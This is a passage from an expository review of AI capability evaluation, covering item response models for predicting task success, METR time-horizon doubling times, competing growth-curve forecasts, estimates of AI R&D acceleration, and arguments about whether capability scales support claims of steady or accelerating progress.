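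Those predictions were nearly as good as those from a fit that includes the results. On SWE-bench Verified, the AUC for untested combinations was 0.930, compared with 0.949 for that fit and 0.852 for a baseline that predicts each task's average pass rate. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, the AUC was 0.923, compared with 0.935 for the fit and 0.839 for the baseline. Predicting results for a new combination is much easier than for a new task, because the task's difficulty can already be estimated from other systems' results. These combinations are also a limited kind of new system, since the formula can't be applied to a newly released language model until someone tests it and its ability can be estimated.

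Adding the two abilities assumes that a good scaffold multiplies the odds of success by the same factor for every language model and on every task. That can't be quite right, since Claude Code nearly doubled Claude Opus 4.5's score on CORE-Bench but gave it no advantage on METR's tasks. Ge and colleagues tried a formula in which some language models gain more from scaffolds than others, and it predicted no better (an AUC of 0.939 for both). However, using only the higher of the two abilities gave 0.937, so this comparison hardly distinguishes a sensible formula from an odd one. Ge and colleagues expect the simple sum to work less well as developers train language models together with their own scaffolds.

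The sum is still a useful starting point for an adaptive test. For 30 combinations left out of the fit, it was off by an average of 0.79 units of ability before the first task. A test with randomly chosen tasks needed about ten tasks to match that accuracy. After about 40 tasks, starting from the sum no longer made a difference.

### Rating questions on fixed scales of demand

The regression weights in this method come from difficulties that depend on which systems were in the data. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, avoid that dependence by rating questions on scales with fixed definitions. They call their collection of rated questions ADeLe, for annotated demand levels. The version of the paper that *Nature* published in April 2026 keeps the main results.

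Each of the 18 scales runs from 0 (no demand) to 5+. Eleven cover capabilities such as logical reasoning, five cover areas of knowledge, and two cover how unusual a question is and how much there is to get through. A nineteenth number measures how hard the answer is to guess. As a rule of thumb, a tenth as many people can answer a question at each successive level, so about one person in 1,000 could answer a level-4 question. Nobody has yet checked this against real populations. GPT-4o rated 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks, and on a sample its ratings agreed well with the consensus of five of the researchers.

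Zhou and colleagues then plot a success curve for each system on each scale. For the point at level 3 of logical reasoning, they calculate the system's success rate on questions rated 3 on that scale and no higher than 3 on any other, so that a failure is unlikely to come from a much heavier demand on another scale. They fit a falling logistic curve to the success rates at the different levels and define the system's ability as the level at which the curve crosses 50%.

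DeepSeek-R1-Distilled-Qwen-14B, for example, has abilities of 4.5 in quantitative reasoning and 4.3 in logical reasoning. A typical school mathematics question from GSM8K has demands of 2 and 1 on those scales, and the model answers 90.5% of them correctly. Questions in the hard part of OlymMATH, a set of olympiad problems, have demands of around 4 and sometimes 5, and the model answers 13.3% correctly. Both benchmarks are meant to test mathematical reasoning, but their different demands explain the large gap in scores.

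Since the ratings don't use any system's results, each system's estimated ability depends only on its own answers. In an item response model, by contrast, adding a few systems changes the estimated difficulties of the tasks and therefore every system's estimated ability.

Zhou and colleagues made their published predictions with random forests, which average many decision trees, rather than with these curves. They trained one for each of 15 language models to turn the 19 numbers directly into a success probability. The accuracy of the predictions is therefore evidence that the ratings are informative, but only indirect evidence for the ability profiles. They compared this method with a random forest that used word embeddings and with a small LLaMA model fine-tuned to predict success from the question's text. Each AUC below was calculated separately for each language model and then averaged,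 so guessing gives 0.5.

On new questions of familiar types, the demand ratings and the fine-tuned model both reached 0.84, and the word embeddings reached about 0.81. On types of question left out of the training data, the figures were 0.81 for the ratings, 0.79 for the fine-tuned model and 0.74 for the embeddings. On whole benchmarks left out of the data, the ratings fell to 0.75 and the alternatives fell much further.

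The AUC measures only ranking, and would be the same if every prediction were 20 percentage points too high. The size of the probability also matters when deciding whether to trust a system with a task. In the online post *recent progress on the science of evaluations*, a co-author of the paper calls the gain in AUC over the fine-tuned model marginal and says calibration improved more. Predictions from the ratings were off by 2.2 percentage points on average, compared with 7.5 for the fine-tuned model.

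Ratings also had some advantage over embeddings in the coding study. When Ge and colleagues predicted results on SWE-bench Pro from three other benchmarks instead of from other SWE-bench Pro tasks, the AUC fell from 0.743 to 0.696 with ratings and from 0.752 to 0.667 with embeddings. Embeddings contain a lot of detail, some of which probably predicts difficulty in only one benchmark. On GSO, however, the two AUCs fell by about the same amount.

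Zhou and colleagues report in the preprint that, on new benchmarks, language models trained to reason at length lost 0.05 to 0.11, while the others lost 0.01 to 0.06. They give two reasons for the overall decline. The 20 benchmarks make different demands, so a new benchmark can combine those demands in a way that the training data never did. There are also few questions hard enough to challenge the strongest models, which still succeed fairly often at level 5.

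This also affects the ability estimates. To make every curve eventually fall, the fit includes an artificial point with 0% success at level 20 and gives it half of the total weight. An ability estimate above 5 therefore depends heavily on that assumption. The strongest model in the study, OpenAI's o1, answered 84% of the questions correctly. For current systems, even more of the curve would presumably lie beyond the data.

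### Estimating human time from AI results

METR's method needs a human completion time for every task. *BRIDGE* (Liu, Gala and colleagues, 2026) estimates that time for tasks that AI systems have attempted but no human has been timed on.

Liu and colleagues fitted one two-parameter model to results on METR's original 170 tasks and four other benchmarks: SWE-bench Verified, MLE-bench (machine-learning competitions), GDPval (work from 44 occupations) and Cybench (cybersecurity contests). About half of the cells had results. They then used METR's tasks to fit a straight line:

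log human time = constant + 0.82 × difficulty

Each extra unit of difficulty multiplies the human time by 2.26, so a task three units harder should take people about 11.5 times as long. The line explained 81% of the variance in log time on METR's tasks. Applied to the other benchmarks, it converts every fitted difficulty into minutes. It also converts a system's ability into minutes, which gives the system's 50% time horizon.

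BRIDGE's time estimates can be checked against SWE-bench Verified, whose tasks people had sorted into four time bands, from under 15 minutes to over 4 hours. The estimates rose from band to band and matched the bands better than two alternatives did. The first, a line based on plain pass rates, gave times that were too short. The second, asking Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2 to estimate the times from the task descriptions, gave times that were too close together.

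On Cybench, 92.3% of the estimates were within a factor of two of the first human solver's time, but the estimates explained only 45% of the variance. Together, these figures suggest that the true times did not differ much among the included tasks, which makes the small errors less impressive. First-solve times also come from the fastest contestants, whereas METR's professionals are new to each project, so the close match in minutes may be partly luck.

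BRIDGE's straight-line relationship between difficulty and task length is doubtful in the range where it is used most. Most of BRIDGE's estimates for SWE-bench Verified were between one minute and one hour, centered at roughly 4 to 15 minutes. That center lies in a range where Nguyen and Fithian found that difficulty barely changes with task length in METR's data, which makes it nearly impossible to infer task length from difficulty. A straight line can still have a high R² over tasks that range from seconds to a working day, even if it fits poorly in this range.

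Some of the other estimates depend on questionable data. Liu and colleagues count each MLE-bench competition as three tasks: submitting a valid entry, beating the median and winning a medal. A medal requires the other two, which violates the assumption that results on different tasks are independent. For GDPval, Gemini 3 Pro judged which attempts succeeded without expert work for comparison, and any errors in its grading carried over into the estimated hours.

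Claude Opus 4.5 provides a rough outside test of BRIDGE. Its only results in the data were on SWE-bench, and BRIDGE used these to rank it first, with a 50% horizon of about two hours. METR measured 4.8 hours on the original suite. METR's interval was wide, so the gap isn't a clear failure for BRIDGE, but it shows how much a horizon can change when it is inferred from results on a different benchmark.

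BRIDGE cannot estimate anything for a task that no system has tried. In principle, an evaluator could time people on a new task and use the line relating difficulty to human completion time in reverse, to estimate how difficult the task is for AI. METR already does something close to this.

### Predicting the effect of more compute or more attempts

A scaling law is a formula that predicts how an AI model's performance changes with resources, such as the computing power used to train it. Developers fit one to small models to decide how to train a large one. The usual method fits a separate curve for each benchmark, and the curve describes only the average score. Truong and colleagues put an item response model in the middle. Ability rises in a straight line with the logarithm of training compute, and the questions' difficulties and slopes turn ability into a score:

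ability = a × log(compute) + b

expected score = average over questions of logistic(slope × (ability − difficulty))

Suppose every tenfold increase in compute adds one unit of ability. On a question with a slope of 1 and a difficulty two units above the current model's ability, the success probability would rise from 12% to 27% and then 50% over two such increases. If the difficulty were instead two units below the model's ability, the probability would rise from 88% to 95% and then 98%. The same linear trend in ability therefore produces different success curves for questions of different difficulty.

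The data came from models with 4 million to 1 billion parameters, trained on 25 different mixtures of text and tested on 37,682 multiple-choice questions from ten benchmarks. Truong and colleagues used five of the mixtures to estimate the questions' parameters. For the other 20, they estimated abilities from just 50 questions per benchmark, extended the line to the largest model size, and predicted which of any two mixtures would score higher at that size. They used the probability that a model gave to the correct option instead of passes and fails.

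Their predictions were as good as those of the best conventional method on three benchmarks and better on four. They failed on the remaining three, BoolQ, HellaSwag and WinoGrande, where nearly all the questions have similar difficulties and slopes and so give little information about ability. Abilities estimated on easy questions also predicted results on hard ones, as with the easy and harder parts of the ARC science test. In every case, though, the difficulties of the hard questions were known because other models had already answered them.

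Truong and colleagues also found in a simulation that difficulty could be estimated about as well from two models' probabilities of passing as from the pass-or-fail results of 64 or more models. But most of the simulated probabilities were within about one percentage point of the item response curve, and real models fall much further from it because they have individual strengths and weaknesses.

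The same approach can predict pass@k. If a model has a 1% chance of solving a question on each attempt, it has a 61% chance of no passes in 50 attempts. An evaluator who then uses the measured rate of zero will predict that the model never solves the question, although its chance of at least one pass in 500 attempts is 99.3%. An item response model can give a better estimate because it also uses other models' results on the question.

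In a small test with 12 language models and 120 questions, this gave more accurate curves than the measured rates did for nearly every model and benchmark. However, using the measured rates directly is a weak baseline, and Truong and colleagues leave the beta-binomial model for future work. They also removed questions with extremely low success rates, even though the research on repeated-sampling power laws found that such questions determine how pass@k behaves at very large k.

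### Where the accuracy falls

The four methods need different data and answer partly different questions, so only some of their results are comparable.

| What is new | Ge and colleagues | Zhou and colleagues | Liu and colleagues | Truong and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task from a known benchmark | AUC 0.76 to 0.84 | AUC 0.84, or 0.81 for a new type of question | Human time only, once AI systems have tried the task | Needs other models' results on the task |
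| Whole benchmark | AUC 0.70 to 0.74 with ratings | AUC 0.75 | Human time only, once AI systems have tried it | Needs other models' results on it |
| System | AUC 0.92 to 0.93 if its language model and scaffold both have results | Needs the system's answers to rated questions | Needs the system's results on some tasks | Needs about 50 questions per benchmark |
| System stronger than any in the data | Not tested | Not tested, and few questions are hard enough | Not tested | Not tested |

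In the coding data, predictions worsen most when results on the task itself are unavailable. On SWE-bench Pro, the AUC is 0.918 with those results, 0.743 with ratings based on other tasks from the same benchmark, and 0.696 with ratings based on other benchmarks. On GSO, the corresponding values are 0.916, 0.778 and 0.743. Running a few existing systems on a new task will therefore often improve a prediction more than describing the task better would. An AUC of 0.74 means that a randomly chosen pass ranks below a randomly chosen fail about a quarter of the time. That is good enough for a first sorting of draft tasks into easy and hard, but a poor basis for trusting a system with a particular job.

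The last row matters most for predicting the next generation of systems, but it is the only one without evidence. Truong and colleagues come closest to providing some, because they extend a line from small models to larger ones. But the five mixtures used to estimate the difficulties apparently included models of the largest size, so models about as strong as the ones predicted had already attempted the questions. BRIDGE has a similar limitation, because Liu and colleagues left out the Cybench tasks that no model solved. The difficulty of a task can't be estimated reliably without a single pass, but those are the tasks on which a stronger system would show its advantage.

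Demand ratings and task features don't have this limit, since GPT-4o can rate a question that every system fails. But their weights still depend on which tasks were hard for past systems, and different tasks may be hard for a new one. Researchers could test this with existing data by fitting each method to results from systems released before a certain date, then predicting how later systems do on tasks the earlier ones never passed.

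## Inferring the speed of AI progress from fitted abilities

The most common way to forecast systems stronger than any tested so far is to plot each system's fitted ability against its release date, draw a line and extend it. With METR's data, the ability is the logarithm of the 50% time horizon, so a straight line means horizons grow exponentially. The line's slope gives the horizon's doubling time.

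Nguyen and Fithian point out that METR's model never uses release dates, so the exponential trend is an empirical pattern, not an assumption of the model. The trend still depends on the choice of systems and tasks.

### METR's doubling times

METR's headline doubling time fell from about 7 months in March 2025 to about 4 in early 2026 and 3.6 in the November 2026 update by Kinniment and colleagues. These figures cover different periods and tasks. The more detailed rows below come from METR's January 2026 comparison of its original and revised task suites.

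| Systems | Tasks | Doubling time | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading systems since 2019 | Original 170 | 196 days | 162 to 223 |
| Since 2023 | Original 170 | 165 days | 129 to 211 |
| Since 2023 | Revised 228 | 131 days | 107 to 161 |
| Since 2024 | Original 170 | 109 days | – |
| Since 2024 | Revised 228 | 89 days | – |
| Public systems, November 2026 update | New suite with longer tasks | about 3.6 months | – |

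On the original tasks, leaving out systems from before 2023 shortens the doubling time from 196 days to 165. Switching to the revised tasks shortens it again, to 131. So about half of the drop from "7 months" to "4 months" came from the new tasks and a slightly different set of systems. The revised suite lowered the horizons of two early versions of GPT-4 and raised those of recent systems, which made the trend line steeper. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different distribution of difficulty.

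The headline figures are weak evidence for the further speedup they seem to show during 2026. For systems since 2024, the January figure was already 89 days (2.9 months), which is shorter than the November figure.

Keeping the tasks fixed gives better evidence of a speedup. On the original suite, the doubling time falls from 196 days to 165 and then 109 as the starting date moves later. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (Greenblatt, 2025) reports a similar pattern, with doubling times of about 210 days historically, 185 in 2024 and 135 in 2025. Short periods contain few systems, though. According to the online post *METR Time Horizons*, METR's first hint of a speedup in 2024 rested on only six data points. The post also predicted that growth would slow again in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) took up a sizable share of computing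 power.

A forecast based on the wrong period can soon prove inaccurate. In January 2026, the longest horizon was about five hours, and the trend since 2019 implied somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of the year. Cotra made a higher median forecast of 24 hours because recent growth had been faster. Within two months, METR had estimated Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at about 12 hours, and Cotra judged the forecast much too conservative.

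### Which errors change a doubling time

A doubling time can be accurate even if every horizon is wrong. If METR's human times are all too long by a factor c, every horizon is too long by the same factor:

log(c × horizon) = log c + log horizon

The extra term moves the line up without changing its slope. Suppose the true horizon rises from 1 hour to 16 hours in 16 months, which is four doublings, or one every 4 months. If METR recorded each time as half its true value, it would measure a rise from 30 minutes to 8 hours, which is still four doublings.

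Now suppose METR times the one-hour tasks correctly but gives the 16-hour tasks to faster people, who finish in 8 hours. The measured horizon rises from 1 hour to 8, only three doublings, so the doubling time becomes 5.3 months. An error that grows with task length therefore changes the estimated speed of progress as well as the estimated level of ability.

This is why the doubling time barely changed in ErnestScribbler's reanalysis, even where the horizons changed a lot. The reanalysis could not test whether stronger people worked on harder tasks.

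The regularization error was also uneven, since METR's correction lowered the 50% horizons of recent systems more than those of earlier systems. The largest reduction, 20%, is about a third of a doubling. The trend since 2023 contains more than eight doublings, so the correction lengthens the doubling time by about 4%. The same reduction would have a much larger effect on a doubling time estimated from a single year of data.

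Even a constant error in the level of horizons shifts a forecast date. A tenfold error is 3.3 doublings, which shifts the date by 23 months if horizons double every 7 months and by 12 months if they double every 3.6 months.

The definition of the horizon can matter more than any of these errors. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?*, another online post, uses METR's data to find the longest task length at which a system is still more reliable than the people METR timed. This horizon doubled every 1.9 months, while the 50% horizon doubled every 6.8 months over the same period. Success rates fall with task length for both people and systems, and the new horizon is the point where the two curves cross. If the curves have similar slopes, a small shift in one moves the crossing point a long way. If both curves are logistic with fixed slopes, and the human slope is 72% of the system's, the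 crossing point moves 3.6 times as fast as the 50% horizon. Both doubling times can be correct, because they describe different quantities.

It is less clear how far the trend extends beyond METR's own tasks. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) found broadly similar growth in other kinds of work, including self-driving and computer use, although results for individual benchmarks were noisy. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, reports that OpenAI's 80% horizon on its own staff's work grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's chart predict. If so, the gap between AI performance on benchmark tasks and on real work is growing, and the benchmark's doubling time is too short to describe progress on real work. Four months of data from one company are not enough to establish a different long-run rate.

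### Four curves that fit equally well

A doubling time describes growth only if the trend is a straight line. In *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, Moss fitted abilities and their growth together, using four shapes for the growth curve. A linear rise in ability makes horizons grow exponentially. A quadratic curve gives accelerating growth, a power law can bend either way, and a saturating curve levels off.

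All four fitted about equally well. Their log-likelihoods on left-out results differed by at most about 6, and their predicted probabilities were almost equally accurate. But the four gave very different dates for when the 50% horizon would reach one month and when it would reach 125 years, which some forecasters use as the threshold for fully automated coding.

| Growth curve | One month: average date (95% interval) | 125 years: average date (95% interval) |
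|---|---|---|
| Linear | September 2028 (March 2028 to May 2029) | July 2032 (June 2031 to October 2033) |
| Quadratic | November 2027 (March 2027 to October 2028) | December 2029 (July 2028 to March 2032) |
| Power law | January 2028 (May 2027 to January 2029) | June 2030 (December 2028 to January 2033) |
| Saturating | Almost never | Almost never |

Each interval is calculated as if its own curve were the right one, so none of them includes the uncertainty about the curve's shape. The linear curve gave a doubling time of 4.3 months, with an interval from 3.7 to 5.1 months. That interval is narrow because it leaves out the possibility that the doubling time will change. Moss also tried a curve that reaches infinity on a definite date, and the data hardly moved that date from the one assumed in the prior.

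A METR researcher replied that the data go back to 2019 and that most of the alternatives would probably fit the early systems badly. When Moss added the older results, the scores became even closer, differing by at most about 3 units, but the older systems produced a bend that no single smooth curve fit well.

The curve's shape also determines how much a stricter standard delays the forecast date. If the system must pass 80% of randomly chosen one-month tasks instead of 50%, the date is 25 months later on the linear curve and 14 months later on the quadratic curve. The quadratic curve's delay is shorter because its growth is accelerating, so it takes less time to close the same gap in level.

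Later results could show which curve fits better. At 4.3 months per doubling, the linear curve would reach a time horizon of one week around the end of 2027. Press reports credited GPT-6 Astra with week-long tasks in November 2026, about a year earlier. This suggests that the trend bends upward, but part of the gap could come from METR's new task suite, whose human completion times are mostly estimates.

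### How quickly an acceleration shows up

Detecting a speedup that has already begun is easier than predicting which curve progress will follow years ahead. An evaluator can fit one line to abilities up to some date and another to those after it, then check whether the second is steeper by more than chance would explain. Using their benchmark index, the forerunner of Epoch's, Ho and colleagues detected an acceleration both in simulated scores that had one built in and in the real scores.

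The time this takes depends on the size of the change and on how far systems scatter around the trend. Suppose leading systems gain one index point a month, a new one appears every month, and their scores scatter around the line with a standard deviation of 2.5 points. After n months of faster progress:

standard error of the extra speed = 2.5/√(1² + 2² + … + n²)

If progress doubles to two points a month, the extra speed exceeds two standard errors after four months. If it rises by only 30%, that takes nine months. Both figures assume the evaluator knows the old trend exactly and when the change began. An evaluator who searches through many possible start dates will find more false alarms, and so needs stronger evidence.

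METR estimated that progress on AECI, Anthropic's internal version of Epoch's index, had been 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, according to EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026). Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR's estimate for capabilities in general was a roughly twofold speedup, with an interval from about 1.3 to 3.

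Outsiders can check little of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Even the comparison period is unclear from the commentary, since Mowshowitz gives it as March 2024 to October 2025, while Cotra's *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) gives the twelve months before October 2025.

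Cotra uses the twofold figure to estimate how much AI speeds up Anthropic's researchers. Capability grows through more computing power and better algorithms. If only the algorithms are improving faster, they must be improving perhaps 2.5 to 3 times as fast for the total to double. Better algorithms require both labor and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, the speedup in labor is the square of the speedup in algorithms. Given uncertainty about the size and cause of the acceleration, Cotra estimates a labor speedup of 4 to 9 times, or about 10 times after accounting for ideas becoming harder to find.

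Squaring magnifies any error in the starting figure. Applying the same steps to the ends of METR's interval, without the last adjustment, gives a labor speedup between about 2 and 25. The steps also assume that equal gains on the index represent equal progress.

### Steady progress can become accelerating progress

Lewis (2026) disputes that assumption in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*. To say that progress is steady, speeding up or twice as fast, one needs an interval scale, such as degrees Celsius, on which a gain of one unit always means the same amount. Lewis argues that no measure of AI capability is an interval scale, because the measures put systems in roughly the right order but the distances between systems depend on choices made by the people who built the measure.

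A small example shows how free those choices are. Suppose the leading system's ability is 1, 2 and 3 in successive years, and the Rasch model describes its results. Now square every ability and every difficulty, and change the response curve to match:

P(pass) = logistic(√ability − √difficulty)

| Year | Ability | Pass rate at difficulty 2 | Squared ability | Pass rate at squared difficulty 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
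| 1 | 1 | 27% | 1 | 27% |
| 2 | 2 | 50% | 4 | 50% |
| 3 | 3 | 73% | 9 | 73% |

Both versions predict the same pass rate for every task, so no set of results can fit one better than the other. On the first scale, the system gains one unit each year. On the second, it gains 3 units in one year and 5 in the next, so progress is accelerating. If we took square roots of the original abilities instead, progress would slow down. The scale can therefore be changed in more ways than by choosing its zero and unit, which changes all distances in the same proportion.

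The choice of scale also affects forecasts. If the latest yearly gain continues for three more years, the predicted ability is 6 on the first scale and 24 on the second, which is equivalent to only 4.9 on the first. For a task of difficulty 6 on the first scale, the two forecasts give pass rates of 50% and 25%. Moss's four growth curves raise much the same problem, since a curve that bends on one scale can be straight on another.

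A sudden change in speed is harder to attribute to the choice of scale. Suppose ability rises by one unit a year until it reaches 3, then by two units a year. On the squared scale, the gain in the year after the change is 3.2 times the gain in the year before. Over a month on either side, the ratio is 2.1, and it approaches 2 as the periods get shorter. This is because a smooth relabeling stretches progress just before and just after the change by almost the same factor. Relabeling can therefore alter the size of a year-long speedup, such as Anthropic's 1.9, but it cannot create or remove an abrupt change in speed.

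A measure can show a speedup when progress is steady if its own scale changes along the way. Lewis suggests this as an explanation for the speedup that both Epoch's index and METR's horizons show in 2024. Many benchmarks released since then test mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning, the skills new reasoning models were trained for, and their fitted slopes are about 1.5 times as steep on average. METR's trend steepens at about the time systems have passed most of its very short tasks and start to gain on longer ones, which Lewis thinks separate systems more sharply. The two measures might therefore share a distortion rather than confirm each other.

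Lewis calls the evidence for this explanation far from conclusive. The benchmarks could have become steeper while the fit correctly accounted for it, in which case the speedup would be real. WeirdML, a single benchmark that stayed the same throughout, shows no such speedup, which supports the explanation.

### Log-odds as a unit

One reply is that the Rasch model supplies a natural unit, since one more unit of ability multiplies the odds of success by 2.72 on every task. The squared scale loses this property, because the steps from 1 to 4 and from 4 to 9 differ in length but multiply the odds by the same factor. If "equal progress" means multiplying the odds by the same factor, the original scale is right and progress in the example is steady.

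The property is also an empirical claim that could be false. An evaluator can test it by running two systems many times on easy and hard tasks and checking whether the ratio of their odds of success stays the same.

The two-parameter model is likely to fail on long tasks. Lewis suggests treating a long task as a chain of short actions that must all succeed. Suppose a system's success rate on a single action rises from 99% to 99.5% and then to 99.75%, so that its odds of success roughly double each time. On tasks of 100 actions, its success rate rises from 37% to 61% and then to 78%, which multiplies its odds by 2.7 and then by 2.3. Progress is steady on short tasks but slowing on long ones, and no choice of slopes in the two-parameter model can fit both patterns.

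Existing benchmark data are also too noisy to determine the shape of the curve. Lewis notes that Ho and colleagues tried replacing the logistic function with a straight line cut off at 0% and 100%, and the fit was practically the same (R² of 0.864 for the logistic and 0.868 for the line). If a system scores 50%, 73% and 88% on one benchmark in successive years, its progress is steady under the logistic curve, but its second gain is a third smaller than its first under the straight line.

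So log-odds give a real unit for success on tasks like those tested when the Rasch model fits well. Lewis's remaining objection is that this unit still measures only success at answering questions. Multiplying the odds of solving mathematics problems by 2.72 need not mean the same gain in mathematical ability each time.

### Human time as a unit

Time horizons are measured in the time humans take to complete tasks, so they don't depend on the scale chosen for ability. If a system passes half of one-hour tasks and its successor passes half of two-hour tasks, squaring the fitted abilities doesn't change either fact. A doubling time is therefore meaningful for METR's tasks, subject to errors in the human times.

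The trend in time horizons measures progress in capability only if we assume how capability relates to the horizon. If capability is proportional to the horizon, the step from Claude Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6, which raised the horizon from 293 minutes to 719, was larger than all earlier progress in AI combined. Lewis finds that absurd. If capability is instead proportional to the logarithm of the horizon, the exponential trend becomes a straight line, much like the one on Epoch's index.

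Lewis leans toward the logarithm, because the time people need seems to grow exponentially as a task gets harder for them. A problem that takes a mathematics student an hour might take an amateur weeks, yet few would call the student hundreds of times as capable. On this view, the exponential growth in horizons partly reflects how people's working time depends on difficulty.

Even on a logarithmic scale of minutes, equal steps don't always correspond to equal steps in ability, because METR's data has a flat stretch between 2 and 30 minutes. Nguyen and Fithian suggest plotting the fitted abilities directly when the conversion to minutes is in doubt. This avoids the uneven conversion, but again leaves open what one unit of ability means.

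### Decisions that need only an order

Many decisions don't depend on the distances between abilities. A buyer choosing between two systems needs to know which one does better on the relevant work. A developer that has promised extra safeguards once a system passes 80% of a fixed set of dangerous tasks needs only the pass rate. Squaring the abilities would change neither the ranking nor the pass rate. Lewis accepts that benchmark scores support such comparisons, and that people can roughly rank some gaps, as when one upgrade is obviously larger than another.

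Other decisions need more than a ranking of systems by ability. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its published set of safety commitments, includes a threshold that applies when AI makes overall capability progress twice as fast as the earlier sustained rate. Cotra thinks Anthropic has already crossed it. A ranking can't settle whether it has, because "twice as fast" compares distances on the ability scale. A threshold stated in terms of particular tasks, or of the labor that AI saves on a fixed research project, would depend less on that scale.

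Lewis suggests that economic measures may be the least bad, since money has a true zero and people care about it directly. Extrapolation is still risky, even with a good unit. One commenter on Lewis's essay noted that if its current trend continued, Anthropic's revenue would equal the rest of the world's economic output in about three years.
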